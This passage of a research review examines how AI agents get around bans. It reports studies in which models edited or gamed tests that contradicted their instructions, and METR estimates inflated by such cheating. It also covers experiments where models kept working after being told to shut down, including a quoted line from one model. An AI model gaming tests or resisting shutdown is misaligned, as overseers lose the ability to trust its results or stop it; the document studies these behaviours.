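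There is better evidence that agents learn to handle types of error they have already met. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall. Part of this difference may be because some types of error are easier to fix. There was little sign that the experience helped with other types, which a new ban would usually require.

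Some obstacles produce no error. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) replaces tools that an agent needs with alternatives and records whether the agent uses their output in later steps. An agent that doesn't notice the substitution has no failure to respond to and can carry a wrong value through the rest of the task.

### Three hundred attempts at 1%

An agent on a long task may get around an obstacle simply by trying often enough. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

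$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

This can happen even if the network doesn't compare plans or learn from its failures. The same arithmetic applies to breaking rules. An agent that obeys a rule 99% of the time has a 95% chance of breaking it at least once in 300 independent occasions. Someone who sees only the violation might mistake it for a deliberate workaround.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though, because the same network makes them all. *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ attempts are worth about

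$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a 1% success rate, the correction gives the following chances of at least one success.

| Attempts | Independent | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 9% |
| 300 | 95% | 53% | 9% |

At $\rho = 0.1$, even an unlimited number of attempts is worth only ten independent ones.

A success rate of 1% can also be an average over tasks with very different success rates. Suppose an agent faces 100 bans and makes 300 independent attempts to get around each one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the agent will get around about 95 of the bans. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on ten of the bans and never on the others, it will get around only those ten.

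Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the consequences of such differences. On a single mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, the failure rate falls much more slowly, because a few very hard problems remain unsolved. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $1/(k+1)$ of the problems remain unsolved after $k$ attempts, or 10% after nine attempts. A single problem with a 50% success rate would remain unsolved after nine attempts only 0.2% of the time.

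Switching to a different model may help less than expected. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent.

Earlier failures also affect later attempts if they stay in the text the model reads. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) found that a calculation assuming independent attempts predicted success within three attempts on 98.6% of a set of software tasks, which was 17.4 percentage points too high. Yang recommends clearing the text before each retry, but in Gumaan's experiments, clearing it caused more exact repetition than any other method. The two findings are compatible because a model that always writes its most probable action will repeat that action when given the same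 text, whereas random sampling can make a fresh start useful.

Recent agents vary a lot between attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks but succeeded every time on only 17.60%. Repeated attempts can therefore greatly raise the chance of success, as long as a failure does not end the task. If a scaffold stopped the agent after three refusals, the 95% chance in the example above would fall to 3%.

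### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

The experiments described so far mostly test whether agents can get past an obstacle. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested whether agents would do so when the only way was to break an instruction. They changed the tests in coding tasks so that correct code would fail, altering a single expected result in one version and adding a test that contradicted an existing one in the other. They told the models to follow the written description and not to edit the tests. A model could therefore pass only by violating its instructions, which the researchers count as cheating.

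GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the real software tasks with one altered result, but on 2.9% of programming-contest problems with the same kind of change. The wording of the instructions also affected how often it cheated. The table shows cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | Looser | over 85% | over 85% |
| Contest problems | Strictest | 1% | 33% |
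| Real software | Strictest | 54% | 49% |
| Real software | Strictest, with an option to hand the task to a human | 9% | 12% |

All the instructions prohibited editing the tests, and the strictest also required the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the real software tasks under the strictest wording and 55% under a looser one, and the option to hand over had much less effect on it. The contest problems and the software tasks also used different scaffolds. This may partly explain the difference between the two sets, because Zhong and colleagues found that models generally cheated more when the scaffold had more tools.

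Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks only from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating didn't depend on getting feedback from a failed attempt and looking for another way. Models also cheated more on tasks that had been easier in their original form.

The methods differed by developer. GPT-5 and o3 used four kinds of cheating, each kind in more than 14% of their successful attempts on contradictory software tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. When the researchers made the tests read-only, Claude Opus 4.1's cheating fell sharply, although other ways of cheating were still possible. A system that searched for the best remaining way to pass should have switched to one of these, so the cheating looks more like a habit than the result of a search. This evidence is limited because the researchers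 enforced the restriction by restoring edited tests before scoring, and a model may not have realized that its usual method no longer worked.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

Cheating can greatly change estimates of what a model can do. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

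| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

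The first estimate, about 11 hours, covers what the model can do within the rules, while the last also counts scores it got without doing the task. Someone who imposes a ban needs to know both. METR's result doesn't show how the model found its exploits. It might have worked them out from the test environment or learned similar ones in training, where models can be rewarded for gaming a score. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

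METR adds that incidents OpenAI had shared with it included attempts by the model to deceive people or get around restrictions.

### The dispute over shutdown instructions

The best-known disagreement about misread instructions concerns experiments in which models kept working after learning they would be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, and that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

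Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that unclear instructions explained much of the behaviour. When they told three models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. There was also no resistance when they told the models that a newer model would replace them. Thorstad concludes that the original experiments are weak evidence that models will resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

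A later study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), partly supports this reply. It inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding tasks and let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorized operator. Across seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The rates were mostly much higher in earlier runs without the signature. For example, Fable 5 failed to comply 23.0% of the time on the second benchmark without the signature and 0.0% with it.

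Uncertainty about who sent the request therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the non-compliance. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task first. When Kimi K3 learned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

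In 77% of the cases of non-compliance in runs without a signature, the agent used no workaround and carried on with the task without explicitly refusing or postponing the shutdown. A model doesn't need to search for a way to avoid shutdown to do this, because it only has to continue what it was already doing.

### Telling search from persistence and misreading

An agent that gets around a ban may have searched for a new route. It may instead have learned in training to keep going until something works, or it may not have understood that the ban applied. These explanations can overlap, since an agent could misread the ban and then search for a way past what it takes to be an ordinary obstacle. The misreading would explain why the agent violated the ban but not how it found a way around it. The table shows the result to expect if only one explanation is true.

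| What the experimenter changes | Fresh search | Persistence learned in training | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains which instruction takes priority and how to comply | The workaround continues unless the agent gives obedience more weight than the task | The workaround mostly continues | The workaround stops |
| Says that nobody needs the result any more | The agent stops | The agent tends to carry on | The agent probably stops |
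| Blocks the workaround but leaves an unfamiliar one | The agent finds the new one | The agent repeats the old one or tries other familiar ones | No clear prediction |
| Makes the usual workaround more costly than another | The agent switches | The agent keeps to the usual one | No clear prediction |

Strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contest problems from over 85% to 1%, which is strong evidence that it had cheated there because it misread the instructions. With the same strict wording, it still cheated on 54% of the software tasks, so misreading is a less convincing explanation for those. Letting it hand the task to a human reduced that rate to 9%. Apparently, GPT-5 could recognize many of the faulty tests and cheated partly because it had no other accepted way to finish.

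*ShutdownMod* includes a scenario close to the second test in the table, in which the agent learned that the team had cancelled its task and would not use its changes. Non-compliance was lowest in this scenario, both on the two benchmarks and in the developer conversations. Like the rats that had eaten their fill of one food, the agents seem to have considered the outcome's value, which is evidence against pure habit. The comparison is imperfect because the messages in the other scenarios also sounded more urgent, and some models may have found them more suspicious.

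An agent that keeps trying can get past a ban by luck, so repeated attempts need a separate check. If an agent gets around a particular ban in 2% of fresh, single attempts, then with 20 independent attempts within one task it would succeed at least once 33% of the time. If it actually succeeds 60% of the time, it is probably using what it learns from its failures. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, it is probably repeating itself. Researchers should compare each ban separately, since averaging over easy and hard bans could make independent attempts look repetitive.
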